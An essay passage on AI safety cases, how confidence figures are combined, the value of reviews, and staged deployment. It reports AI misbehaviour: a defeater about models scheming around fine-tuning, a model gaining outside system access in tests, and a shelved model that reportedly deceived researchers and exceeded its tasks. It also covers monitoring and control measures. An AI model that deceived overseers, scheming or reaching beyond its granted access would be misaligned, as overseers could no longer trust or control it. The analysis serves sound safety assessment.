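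The top claim still doesn't quite follow from these three subclaims, because a switch might respond too late, or something the model omits might change the flow. The case therefore needs a *side condition*, a statement that must be true for the claim above to follow from the subclaims. Here, the side condition is that nothing outside the model affects the load on a line enough to matter. In logic a side condition is just another premise, but Bloomfield and Rushby list it separately because much of the remaining doubt is often about side conditions.

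They also separate what was measured from what the developer concludes from it. A report might show that tests reached a certain proportion of a program's code. The developer wants to conclude that the program contains no unreachable code, meaning leftover instructions that should never run but might do so after a fault. That conclusion requires a theory connecting test coverage to unreachable code, and the side condition that the developer measured the code the machine executes, not the source code people wrote.

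### Logic, then challenge, then numbers

In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, reviewers assess a safety case in a fixed order, starting with the logic. They check that each claim follows from the subclaims and side condition beneath it, and that the evidence is strong enough to treat the lowest claims as true. Barrett and colleagues point out that the strength of evidence depends on how much it changes the assessor's confidence in a claim, not on how confident the assessor is after seeing it, because they may have been just as confident before.

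Next, reviewers look for *defeaters*, which are specific reasons a step might fail. Some defeaters contradict the claim itself, such as a record of the controller overloading a line. Others discredit the evidence, such as a discovery that the instruments measuring the lines were faulty. Others break the link between the evidence and the claim. For example, accurate measurements from a cool week reveal little about a heatwave.

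While a defeater remains open, the claim it affects and every claim above it count as unsupported. The people writing the safety case can refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept the remaining doubt after showing that its risk is negligible. Bloomfield and Rushby would count these small doubts because they can add up. For example, ten minor warnings from a code-checking tool might be acceptable where a hundred would not be.

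Barrett and colleagues recommend that the people who write a safety case search it for flaws first, for example by imagining that the case has failed and asking why. Coworkers who had no part in writing it should search next, and then outsiders. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of inadvertent launch. Someone involved said the reviewers found it partly because they were not strongly biased towards confirming that the system was safe.

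Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems, 12 of whom had used defeaters. One interviewee's team had written a safety case for every release of its product. When it first searched systematically for doubts, it found about 25 problems it had never noticed, about a dozen of which were hard to fix. Several interviewees said they never knew when to stop looking. A safety case with no open defeaters is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the search for them was thorough.

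Numbers come last, and only for a case that has survived the other two stages.

### Seven components of a cyber-misuse case

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a published template for arguing that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test a system for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so part of the template relies on noticing new attacks after release. The team expanded this part into a claim that the developer could detect a novel attack and take the system offline within seven days. They made up the percentages to illustrate the method:

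| Subclaim | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the side condition | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Staff update the safety case within five more days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| The developer takes the system offline within one more day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

Another side condition is that the three steps follow one another without delay, and the team gave this 80%. Multiplying all seven figures gives 17%. A more cautious rule adds up the doubts, so it doesn't require the components to be independent. It gives zero, because the doubts total more than 100%.

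They then calculated that 95% confidence in the seven-day claim would require about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components under either rule. The grid operator's 99% target would require about 99.9% in each. These seven components were only a fragment of a full safety case. Diemert and colleagues mention an industrial case with around 500 elements, and 500 components that all had to be true would need 99.99% each for an overall 95%. Barrett and colleagues thought even 99.3% would be extremely difficult to reach for claims about how people and companies will behave.

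The 17% is the chance that every step of this argument succeeds, but the top claim can be true even if a step fails. If detection takes two days and the update takes three, the first subclaim is false, but the developer can still meet the seven-day limit. Subclaims have to be sufficient for the top claim but don't have to be necessary, so multiplying their probabilities understates confidence in the claim when it could be true without them.

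### A panel of language models

Someone has to estimate the figures that the rest of the argument depends on. Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. In place of human experts, they used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, prompted to answer as economists, policy analysts and so on. They ran up to five rounds, stopping early if the estimates came close enough together.

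They tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions posted on the forecasting site Metaculus after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its percentages were closer to how often the events happened. The team then asked it about eight defeaters from the cyber template. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, and gave the eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning, 19%. When the team ran the whole procedure ten times, the answers usually varied by a few percentage points.

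Repeatable answers help an outsider check a developer's figures, but they may be consistently wrong. Fifty copies of one model have learned from the same data, so agreement among them is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people who have studied the question separately. Good calibration isn't enough either. If 40% of the questions turn out "yes", a forecaster who answers 40% to all of them is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish the likely questions from the unlikely ones.

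The panel also differed most from Metaculus on complex political and organisational questions, and whether executives would shut down a profitable system is that kind of question. A current model would probably forecast better, but copies of it would still make the same mistakes as each other. It also seems unwise to let a language model settle how likely language models are to scheme. The team suggested mixing human and AI forecasters.

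### Why multiplying is not a general rule

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts throughout a safety case, but in their December 2025 report they dropped both as general rules. Each extra subclaim lowers the result, so the top claim of a large case always scores very low, and a thorough case can score worse than a careless one that skips steps. The rules also don't account for why a claim has several subclaims. Logically, all of them must be true, but two subclaims may be steps that must both succeed or two ways of checking the same thing, and these should affect confidence very differently.

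For three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%, the rules give:

| Relation between the subclaims | Rule | Combined confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checks of the same thing | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |
| Checks that overlap completely | Take the highest confidence | 90% |
| Separate parts of the problem, equally important | Average the confidences | 85% |
| Independent steps that must all succeed | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
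| Steps that must all succeed, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | at least 55% |

Their main example of independent checks concerns unreachable code. Testing gives 95% confidence that there is none, and static analysis, which doesn't run the code, gives 90%. If the two methods fail for unrelated reasons, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%. If static analysis can find only what testing would also find, confidence stays at 95%. How the methods' failures are related matters even more when the evidence is weak. Two checks at 49% each could combine to anything between 49% and 98%.

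When a problem is split into separate parts, Bloomfield and Rushby weight the confidence in each part by its share of the risk. In their example, one hazard alone accounts for 60% of the risk, another alone for 30%, and everything else for 10%. Confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% in these parts give a weighted average of 90.5%. Multiplying this by 99% confidence that the three parts cover everything gives an overall confidence of 89.6%.

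The average is right when only one of the parts will apply, as when a single flight meets one kind of weather, but it is too high if every part has to go well. Suppose the grid operator is 99.9% confident in the controller during ordinary weather and 90% confident in it during heatwaves, which make up 5% of the year. The weighted average is 99.4%. But if the year will certainly include a heatwave, the operator can't be more than 90% confident of getting through the year without an overload.

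The weights can also represent shares of the original doubt, in which case 90.5% is the share that the evidence has removed. This figure equals the probability that the claim is true only if the assessor began with no confidence in the claim.

### What happens if the side condition is false

The 99.5% figure for unreachable code depends on the side condition that testing and static analysis are diverse and independent. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that the assessors are 90% confident of this and multiply the two figures to get 89.5%. They conclude that diversity adds little when confidence in the side condition is low.

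But 89.5% is lower than the 95% from testing alone. Nothing in the example counts against the testing, so a second, favourable check should not have lowered confidence. A developer who followed this rule would get a higher score by leaving out the static analysis.

The trouble is that multiplying gives the claim no chance of being true if the side condition is false. The full calculation has two parts, where *c* is the confidence that would remain if the two methods were not independent:

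0.90 × 99.5% + 0.10 × *c*

Setting *c* to zero gives 89.5%. If the methods overlap completely, though, the testing is still worth 95%, and the total is about 99.05%. Someone with a 99% target would act on the second figure but not on the first.

Some side conditions do more damage when they fail. If the developer measured the tests on the wrong version of the code, the 95% is in doubt, and *c* could be far lower. For each side condition, an assessor should ask how much support for the claim would remain if it were false. Multiplying still gives a lower bound, because *c* can't be less than zero. The formula for overall risk at the end of Bloomfield and Rushby's report includes both parts and has the same form as the sum for an unsound argument.

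### When two lines of evidence share a weakness

Checks that look different can fail for the same reason. Suppose testing and static analysis both rely on the same list of places where the program can start running, and there is a 3% chance that a gap in the list makes both miss the same unreachable code. That 3% is already included in the 5% and 10% doubts, but neither method can catch what the other misses because of the gap. The combined doubt is then about 3.1%, six times the result of multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent. Improving the static analysis would hardly reduce it, but someone could check the list in an afternoon.

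Two lines of evidence can also add up to less than expected even when they share no flaw. Suppose that before seeing either result, the assessor was already 80% confident that the program had no unreachable code, because this team's programs rarely contain any. Testing alone would raise that confidence to 95%, and static analysis alone would raise it to 90%. Both figures include the same initial 80%, so multiplying the remaining doubts of 5% and 10% counts it twice and overstates the combined confidence.

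Likelihood ratios avoid this. The odds against the claim start at 1 to 4, and testing lowers them to 1 to 19. Static analysis alone would have lowered the starting odds to 1 to 9, a reduction by a factor of 2.25. Applying the same factor after testing gives odds of about 1 to 43, or 97.7% confidence in the claim. The shortcut is nearly right only if the assessor started at about 50% confidence.

When the dependence is more complicated, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of which factors influence which others, with a probability for each combination. Bev Littlewood and David Wright built one in 2007 for an argument that combined testing with formal verification, to explore how much confidence the extra kind of evidence adds.

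In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers use one specification to derive both the program and the test oracle, which decides whether each test result is right. If the specification is wrong, both may well be wrong too. On their figures, confidence that the program is correct rises only from 98.5% before testing to 99.5% after it passes, because an incorrect program would pass 33% of the time. If the engineers test only when they are highly confident that the specification is testable, an incorrect program passes 13% of the time, and confidence after a pass is 99.85%.

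They admit that these numbers were "plucked from the air". The network still helps locate the problem, since it traces much of the weakness to the oracle, which the original argument assumed to be correct.

### The case against a single number

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a study for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 techniques and found that nine produced implausible results. They couldn't fairly test the other three because the published examples were missing or unsuitable. They kept as close as possible to the inventors' own examples so that nobody could easily blame the results on misuse of the techniques.

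One method scored how sufficient the evidence was for a system with 21 hazards. When Graydon and Holloway replaced good evidence about one hazard with strong evidence that it was not under control, the overall score fell only from 80% to 77%. They then described 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, and the score fell to 8%.

In another method, cutting confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 85% to 0.1% lowered confidence that the system was safe only from 89% to 86%. A third method used a questionnaire to rate a record of hazards, and a record written by a hopelessly incompetent engineer and checked by an equally incompetent colleague got the highest rating.

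Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would never reach these calculations. Reviewers would refuse to accept a subclaim with strong evidence against it, and the case would fail on logic before anyone calculated anything. This reply works for the extreme examples, but less well for a subclaim that is merely weak. If reviewers accept nineteen equally weighted subclaims at 99% and one at 80%, the average is 98%, and anyone who looks only at the average will miss the weak one.

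Graydon and Holloway also object to results that depend on how the writers of a safety case divide the argument. With one subclaim at 95% and another at 50%, the plain average is 72.5%. Splitting the stronger one into ten subclaims, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, since problems usually divide naturally and each smaller piece of evidence would deserve less confidence. Weighting the subclaims is a better answer. The result stays at 72.5% if the ten pieces share the weight of the original subclaim, although somebody then has to justify the weights.

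The reply doesn't address Graydon and Holloway's more basic complaint that nobody had shown such figures to be trustworthy in practice. Graydon and Holloway suggested checking whether different people get similar results from the same argument, whether different reasonable arguments for the same system give similar results, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby show that their rules give sensible answers in examples, but they offer no test of this kind.

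Practitioners are sceptical too. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 of them, and 13 had a negative opinion of numerical methods while one had a positive opinion. Some thought a baseless number was worse than no number, because people who trust numbers elsewhere in engineering would trust it as well. Another expected a regulator who heard "86%" to ask for proof of that figure. The interviews are better evidence that the methods are unpopular than that they fail, because the researchers recruited through their own professional networks, and 11 of the 13 critics knew of numerical methods but had never used one on a real system.

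In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise frontier AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not just because aircraft don't crash in tests. They want a safety case to begin with a systematic search for hazards and to continue until the developer retires the system. Otherwise the case can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision somebody has already made.

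This seems right, although AI developers understand the effects of their design decisions much less well than engine makers do. For example, a record of what a developer removed from the training data is evidence about a model's dangerous knowledge, and this evidence doesn't depend on how the model behaves in tests. The criticism also limits what we can conclude from any combined figure. If a case covers two hazards and omits a third, 99% confidence in its subclaims doesn't measure the risk from the third.

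### Arguing for a conclusion

The people who write a safety case usually want to release the system. Barrett and colleagues call reasoning toward such a goal "goal-oriented", as opposed to reasoning that aims only at accuracy. It could lead even an honest developer to test a model on tasks unlikely to reveal a dangerous ability. Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. They reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development.

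Barrett and colleagues accept that the people who write a safety case will be biased, and propose giving other people the job of attacking it. In court, similarly, a defence lawyer doesn't have to be impartial because a prosecutor argues the other side. But this approach can fail if reviewers lack a prosecutor's independence from the defendant and power to demand documents. A reviewer who is paid by the developer, has two weeks and sees only the finished case can't balance a team that has spent months on it.

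Numbers can make the bias harder to see. A writer who is slightly generous about each of seven components, giving 99.3% where 98% would be fair, raises the combined probability from 87% to 95%, though no single figure looks unreasonable. So the people who write a safety case, like the grid vendor's engineers, shouldn't supply the probabilities themselves.

### What a combined figure can be used for

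Confidence figures are most safely used for comparisons. In the cyber-misuse fragment, Barrett and colleagues estimated that refuting the defeater about slow detection would raise overall confidence from 17% to 25%, while refuting the one about executives ignoring the shutdown procedure would raise it only to 20%. Because the figures multiply, the ratio between these two results doesn't depend on the five components that neither defeater affects, so the ranking can be right even if the 17% is badly wrong. Barrett and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby, in earlier work, said the absolute values meant little and recommended using them only for comparisons like this.

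A decision-maker with a confidence target still needs an absolute figure. This should be the probability that the claim is true, not the probability that every step of the argument succeeds, and it should be accompanied by how much it changes under different assumptions about dependence. For the unreachable code, if static analysis cannot lower confidence, then confidence is at least 95% however the two methods are related. That meets a 90% target without any argument about independence. For a 99% target, the answer depends on whether the methods share a weakness, so finding that out is more useful than making either method's figure more precise.

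## Buying more assurance, acting on a smaller scale, or waiting

The grid operator is 99.4% confident that the controller will not overload a line, just above the 99% target. Switching the controller on now looks worthwhile, but the operator could first pay someone to search for flaws in the vendor's argument. The *value of information* is the expected gain from learning something before deciding, rather than deciding now. The search is worth buying only if that gain exceeds its price plus any losses from delay.

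### What makes a check worth paying for

Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) showed how to calculate what a decision-maker should spend on sampling before choosing. A result has value only if it changes the choice, and that value is how much better the new choice is than the old one. The expected value of a check is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities, and the net gain is that average minus the cost of the check. No real check is worth more than one that always reveals the truth, so the value of such a perfect check is the most anyone should spend.

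In a 1966 paper reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), Howard distinguished the value of information from its amount. Claude Shannon's theory of communication measures the amount using probabilities alone. If someone is as likely to lose everything in the stock market as to have whale steak for supper, news of either event contains the same amount of information, but the value of the news depends on what the person can do with it.

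Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. Its own costs could be anything from $0 to, say, $1 million, and the lowest rival bid anything from $0 to $2 million, with all values equally likely. The best bid is $1.25 million, for an expected profit of about $281,000. Learning its own costs would add about $10,000 to that, while learning the rival's bid would add about $281,000, or 27 times as much, though the range of possible bids is only twice as wide. A company that knows the rival's bid can win the contract whenever it wants by bidding slightly less, whereas knowing its own costs changes its best bid only a little.

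Safety reviews can go wrong in the same way, by concentrating on what is most uncertain or easiest to study instead of what would change the decision.

### The price of a second opinion

Acting now has an expected gain of 9.94 million and an expected loss of 5.94 million, for a net expected gain of 4.0 million. With perfect information, the operator would keep the controller off whenever the claim was false and avoid the whole expected loss. A review of the claim therefore cannot be worth more than 5.94 million.

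Suppose a review by an engineering firm would catch half of the flaws that would lead to an overload, and would raise a false alarm 2% of the time when there is no such flaw. The operator would switch the controller on after a clean report and leave it off after an alarm. Catching half of the flaws avoids half of the expected loss, or 2.97 million, while false alarms forfeit 2% of the expected gain, or 0.20 million. The review is worth the difference, 2.77 million.

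If the first review costs 2 million, the operator should buy it. A clean report would raise confidence to 99.7%, and a second, independent review of the same quality would then be worth only 1.32 million. If the second review also costs 2 million, the operator should stop after the first.

Delay can reverse this decision. Suppose the controller will be obsolete at the end of the year, so each month of review leaves one less month to use it. If gains and risks build up evenly over the year, a review lasting more than about six weeks is no longer worth its price of 2 million.

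Some reviews can't improve the decision, even if they are free. If a firm raises alarms equally often whether or not there is a flaw, its report leaves confidence at 99.4%. A firm that catches half of the dangerous flaws but raises false alarms 30% of the time when there is no flaw is no more useful here, because confidence would still be just above 99% after an alarm and the operator should act anyway. Before paying for a review, it helps to write down what the operator would do after each possible result. If the operator would launch in every case, the review can't prevent a bad launch, though it may reassure the public.

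The value of the same review depends heavily on how confident the operator is beforehand:

| Confidence before the review | Best choice without it | Value of perfect information | Value of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | Don't act | 9.80 million | 0 |
| 98.8% | Don't act | 9.88 million | 3.74 million |
| 99% | Either | 9.90 million | 4.75 million |
| 99.4% | Act | 5.94 million | 2.77 million |
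| 99.9% | Act | 0.99 million | 0.30 million |
| 99.99% | Act | 0.10 million | 0 |

Information is worth most near the target, where a modest amount of evidence can change the decision. At 98% the operator has more doubt, but one clean review isn't enough to justify acting, so a single review is worth nothing by itself. Two clean reviews would be enough, and the two reviews together are worth 4.46 million. Howard found a smaller effect of the same kind in the bidding example, where learning both unknowns was worth slightly more than the sum of their separate values. So an operator below the target should consider the whole series of reviews before concluding that the first isn't worth buying.

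These figures give every dollar the same weight. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* notes that analysts typically use the expected monetary benefit when the decision-maker is risk-neutral, and that risk-sensitive people need other measures. An operator who treats a $990 million loss as if it were $1,500 million would value the first review at $4.3 million and, after a clean result, the second at $2.1 million, so that operator should buy both.

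### When the estimates are wrong

One objection is that the operator has to calculate the value of a review from the same beliefs the review is meant to test. Howard acknowledged this explicitly. In his example, the company can use only its prior probabilities for what the clairvoyant will say until the clairvoyant speaks.

This causes most trouble for overconfident people, because the calculation can discourage them from checking when checking would help most. For example, an operator who is 99.9% confident in the claim when only 98.8% is justified will value the review at 0.30 million and refuse to pay 2 million for it, even though it is worth 3.74 million.

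The operator can use a range of estimates to decide whether to buy the review. Its engineers could defend any confidence from 98.2% to 99.8%. The review is worth about 0.7 million at the bottom of that range, 0.8 million at the top and more everywhere between. At a price of 0.5 million, the operator should buy it whichever estimate is right. At 2 million, the decision depends on which estimate the operator accepts, and the calculation can't determine which one it should accept.

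The operator also has to know what share of dangerous flaws the reviewers catch. At 99.4% confidence and a price of 2 million, they must catch at least 37% for the review to be worth its price. The operator could measure this by planting known flaws in a copy of the grid model and counting how many the reviewers find, although planted flaws may be easier to spot than real ones.

The calculation can also undervalue a review, because it includes only the possibilities somebody listed. Suppose a reviewer notices that the controller can cut off a hospital without overloading any line. That discovery may be worth more than everything in the operator's table, but the estimate of the review's value didn't include it. This is a reason to give at least one reviewer a broad brief instead of a checklist.

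Raiffa and Schlaifer took the probabilities as given. They thought people should use intuition to choose which options to consider, then use formal analysis only where they expect it to be worthwhile. They still preferred their method to the usual practice of treating the numbers .05 and .95 with "superstitious awe". For the grid, the calculation is precise enough to justify rejecting a review at 10 million and accepting one at 0.5 million, but not to distinguish reliably between prices of 2.7 and 2.8 million.

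### Stopping for precision or for a decision

Every additional trial of an AI model costs money, so testers repeatedly have to choose whether to run more trials or stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes *optstop*, a program from the UK AI Security Institute that determines when an evaluation has enough data.

Evaluators usually ask a model each question a fixed number of times. Optstop instead updates its estimate of the model's score as the answers come in, and calculates a range that should contain the true score with 97% probability. It stops when the range is narrower than a chosen width (5 percentage points in the main experiment). It does this for each question and for the test as a whole, so it can drop a question whose answers are predictable and continue with one whose answers vary. As a fallback, it also stops when more data barely narrows the range.

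Pilditch tried it in nine settings, combining three kinds of scoring (right or wrong, marks from 0 to 10, and continuous) with low, medium and high performance. In each setting, the program ran about 2,000 trials to the end and recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials, and scores from the shortened runs differed from those of the full runs by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most.

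That is a large saving for measuring typical performance, but measuring the rare failures that matter for safety requires more caution. When the estimated success rate falls below 1%, Optstop treats its range as five times wider than it is, which makes it sample for longer. The lowest score in the nine settings was about 5%, so the main experiment never used this safeguard.

Pilditch tested the safeguard separately on simulated data with a success rate of about 0.65%. Without the safeguard, the program stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With it, the program continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. The test set the safeguard to switch on below 10%, but the default threshold is 1%. If the default setting relies on the same early estimate of 2.7%, it would not have switched the safeguard on in time. An evaluator looking for rare dangerous behaviour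 should therefore raise the threshold or set a minimum number of trials.

Precision is also the wrong goal for some decisions. Pilditch distinguishes stopping rules that aim for a precise estimate from rules that stop once there is enough evidence to choose between hypotheses. The second kind goes back to Abraham Wald's work on quality control. Optstop is the first kind and suits someone who wants to know how well a model performs.

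Someone making a decision may need far less data than optstop uses, or far more. In the setting where a model answered about half of the questions correctly, optstop used roughly 800 trials. If the decision had depended only on whether the score was above 10%, about 20 questions would have been enough, because a model with a true score of 10% would get ten or more of them right less than once in 100,000 attempts. But if a release is acceptable only when the harm rate is below one in 1,000, a range 5 points wide is useless, and even the safeguard's 1-point range can't separate 0.1% from 0.9%.

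For the grid operator, a single review is worth its price of 2 million only when confidence is between about 98.5% and 99.6%. The operator should act if confidence is higher, and either commit to several reviews or leave the controller off if it is lower.

Stopping early doesn't bias the conclusion if the assessor updates on all the evidence, because what the data imply about the system usually doesn't depend on why someone stopped collecting them. Raiffa and Schlaifer made this point in 1961, and Pilditch relies on it too. But the reason for stopping matters a great deal if a vendor commissions reviews until one comes back clean and shows the operator only that one.

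### When no number of reviews is enough

Now suppose a false claim could black out a whole region and cost 99,990 million. The target confidence rises to 99.99%. Each clean review roughly halves the odds against the claim, so raising confidence from 99.4% to the target takes seven clean, independent reviews. Six would fall just short, at 99.989%.

Seven reviews could meet the target, but they aren't worth buying. Even if the operator stopped at the first alarm, they would cost about 13 million on average, and the controller can gain at most 10 million.

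The seven reviews may not be enough. Suppose a tenth of the dangerous flaws are invisible to every reviewer, perhaps because all of them rely on the same table of line capacities. The operator started with 0.6% doubt, so about 0.06 percentage points of that doubt come from flaws that no review can find. Confidence can't rise above about 99.94%, however many reviews the operator buys. The target is reachable only if fewer than about one in 60 dangerous flaws are invisible to every reviewer.

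A shared blind spot therefore leaves a minimum level of doubt that more reviews with the same blind spot can't reduce. This minimum is harmless when the target is 99%, but it can matter more than anything else when the target is much higher. It is also hard to estimate, since no reviewer can report flaws that all of them missed. The best evidence is probably a record of failures in similar systems that had passed several reviews. Without such a record, it would be rash to assume that the share of flaws every reviewer would miss is as low as one in 60.

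Spending more money can still help if it goes toward a different kind of evidence. Measuring the real lines would reveal errors in the table that rereading it could not. Otherwise, the operator has to reduce the possible loss.

### Acting on a smaller scale

The operator could let the controller run a few lines in one district for a year. Suppose this pilot would gain 1 million if the claim is true and lose at most 99 million if it is false. The operator already meets the pilot's target of 99%, and the pilot would gain 0.4 million on average. Running the controller everywhere would lose 590 million on average if the possible loss were 99,990 million.

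Shrinking a project doesn't by itself lower the confidence it needs. The original full-scale plan, with a gain of 10 million and a loss of 990 million, has the same 99% target as the pilot, because both amounts are ten times larger. The pilot helps in the regional case because it cuts the gain by a factor of ten and the loss by a factor of about a thousand.

The case for the pilot then depends on the cap of 99 million, which is another claim that somebody has to verify. At 99.4% confidence, the pilot is worthwhile only if the average loss from a false claim is below about 166 million. The average loss would exceed that if there were more than a one in 1,500 chance that trouble in the district would spread and cause the regional blackout.

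Before a pilot, the operator should first establish how far damage could spread. A pilot on a power grid should be in a district connected to the rest of the grid by a few lines with automatic breakers, rather than in the middle of the network. For an AI model, the equivalent is a limit on which accounts, networks and customers it can affect. The limit should hold even if the model behaves badly, so instructing the model to stay within it is not enough.

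The operator must also be able to undo the action. Control-room staff can take back control of the switches if they still remember how to run the lines themselves. A developer can withdraw access to a model on its own servers, but once it publishes the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine what the model does), other people have copies and the developer can't get them back. Releasing the weights to a few people first is therefore a poor pilot, because any of them could pass the weights on.

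Monitoring helps only if it leads to action before the damage is done. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI introduced a rule in August 2026 that staff must halt the process that caused a security alert if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Stopping is a sensible default when there is doubt, but 30 minutes may still be too long for a model that can copy files in seconds, or for an overloaded power line. The company estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors, and any estimate of the gain from a pilot should account for such overhead.

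The conditions for stopping should be in writing before the pilot begins, when nobody has results to defend. The grid operator might agree to switch the controller off after any command that takes a line above 95% of its capacity. Without such a rule, people can explain away each incident as a special case. Permission should also expire when the system or its surroundings change. If the vendor updates the controller, for example, the permission should end because the operator approved the earlier version.

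A pilot can reveal problems that earlier tests missed. In July 2026, OpenAI described a pilot of an internal model that works by itself for long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model behaved in unwanted ways that existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests for this behavior, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under monitoring. This is the company's own account, and we can't tell from it how many problems the monitoring missed. But limiting the model's use helped, because the same problems would have done more harm and been harder to reverse if OpenAI had discovered them only after a public release.

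Evidence from a pilot can be misleading when the operator expands to other districts. A year without problems in one district is weak evidence about lines elsewhere for which the vendor's model may be wrong. The operator should choose a pilot district that includes the conditions the engineers worry about, even though an easier one would be more likely to produce a clean result.

### Whether AI models look before they act

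A company may leave the choice between checking and acting to an AI agent. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested how four models make this choice, using a benchmark called SAFE. Each model plays someone about to deploy a system in a field such as healthcare or fraud detection. It can inspect safety evidence first or deploy at once. A successful deployment earns 100 points, a failed one loses 150, and cancelling scores zero.

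Tafveez varied how likely a problem was, how serious it would be, how the prompt described the evidence, and whether inspecting cost 0, 10, 30 or 60 points. In one further condition, inspecting could trigger a review that might cancel the project. When the prompt offered a named report, the models inspected at very different rates:

| Model | Share of runs in which it inspected |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.3% |
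| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.4% |
| o3 | 48.3% |

Inspecting more often isn't always better. Opus 4.8 inspected 85% of the time even when the expected problem was a documentation error that affected no one, which is wasteful if inspecting takes any time or money. OpenAI's o3 inspected in 15% of those cases and in 89% of the most serious ones.

Tafveez emphasises that the models responded much less to probability than to severity. Raising the chance of a problem from 10% to 70% increased inspection by at most 21 percentage points. The payoffs make this less surprising. If a serious problem would make the launch fail, inspecting is worth 150 points times the problem's probability, or 15 points at 10% and 105 at 70%. An agent maximising its expected score would therefore pay 10 points but not 30 at 10%, and any of the listed prices at 70%. If minor problems don't make a launch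 fail, evidence about them is worth nothing at any probability. Averaged over all the severities and the four prices, such an agent would increase inspection by only about 25 percentage points.

The effect of wording is more worrying. Tafveez took cases in which a model had skipped the evidence, and described that evidence as a report that might exist instead of as scattered background records. The new wording gave no information about how likely or serious a problem was, but between 48% and 80% of these decisions changed. The models' explanations often didn't mention the wording. Tafveez chose cases that were likely to be close calls, so the percentages don't apply to decisions in general.

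Once they had inspected, the models stopped the launch in 88% to 100% of the cases that called for it. The scenarios are artificial, with the option to inspect and its price spelled out, and newer models may behave differently. Still, a company that wants an agent to check before acting would be wise to build the check into the procedure, so that the agent can't skip it because of how a request is worded.

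### Waiting to learn something

Waiting can be worthwhile when new evidence will arrive anyway. *Sequential Decisions* gives the basic theorem that postponing a decision is strictly better than deciding now if the delay lets someone see free evidence that might change the decision.

More evidence may arrive at no extra cost, but waiting for it delays the benefits of acting. Four-fifths of the grid operator's doubt is about the vendor's grid model. Suppose a survey of the lines, already under way and paid for, will reveal every serious fault in that model within three months. If the controller will be obsolete at the end of the year, the operator gives up a quarter of its benefits by waiting, but the expected value of acting afterwards is 6.6 million, compared with 4.0 million now. Waiting for the survey would be better than acting now if it took less than about six and a half months. Without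 the survey, the operator would lose 1 million in expected value by waiting three months and learn nothing.

OpenAI chose to wait several times in 2026. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was slowing work on a model called Astra because "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". OpenAI had not established that the model had these capabilities, but its safety rules required stronger safeguards when it could not rule them out. It planned more testing and security before any release.

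The company also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company did so because of the early evidence about Astra and an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In that incident, an unreleased OpenAI model other than Astra gained access to outside systems during internal tests.

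After the two weeks, the largest planned run stayed on hold while OpenAI carried out smaller training runs and evaluations to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". The company combined three of the grid operator's options: waiting on the most dangerous step, acting on a smaller scale and using the time to gain more assurance. This is much better than a pause in which nobody learns anything. But OpenAI gave no date for resuming and didn't specify how much evidence would be enough. A company with no stated rule for when to resume may do so because it has become impatient, and outsiders would have no way to tell.

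The delay was expensive. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had "incurred great cost" in making the changes. Experts had told Fortune that investigating the incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million in computing alone.

In September OpenAI decided not to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. It confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). This time the reason was a bad result rather than an inability to rule one out. In internal tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report recounted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). The tests were worth running because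 the company was prepared to cancel a launch because of the results.

Cancelling also meant giving up less than it might have, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and customers lost only an improvement. A developer that already has a good model on sale can more easily demand more evidence about the next one.

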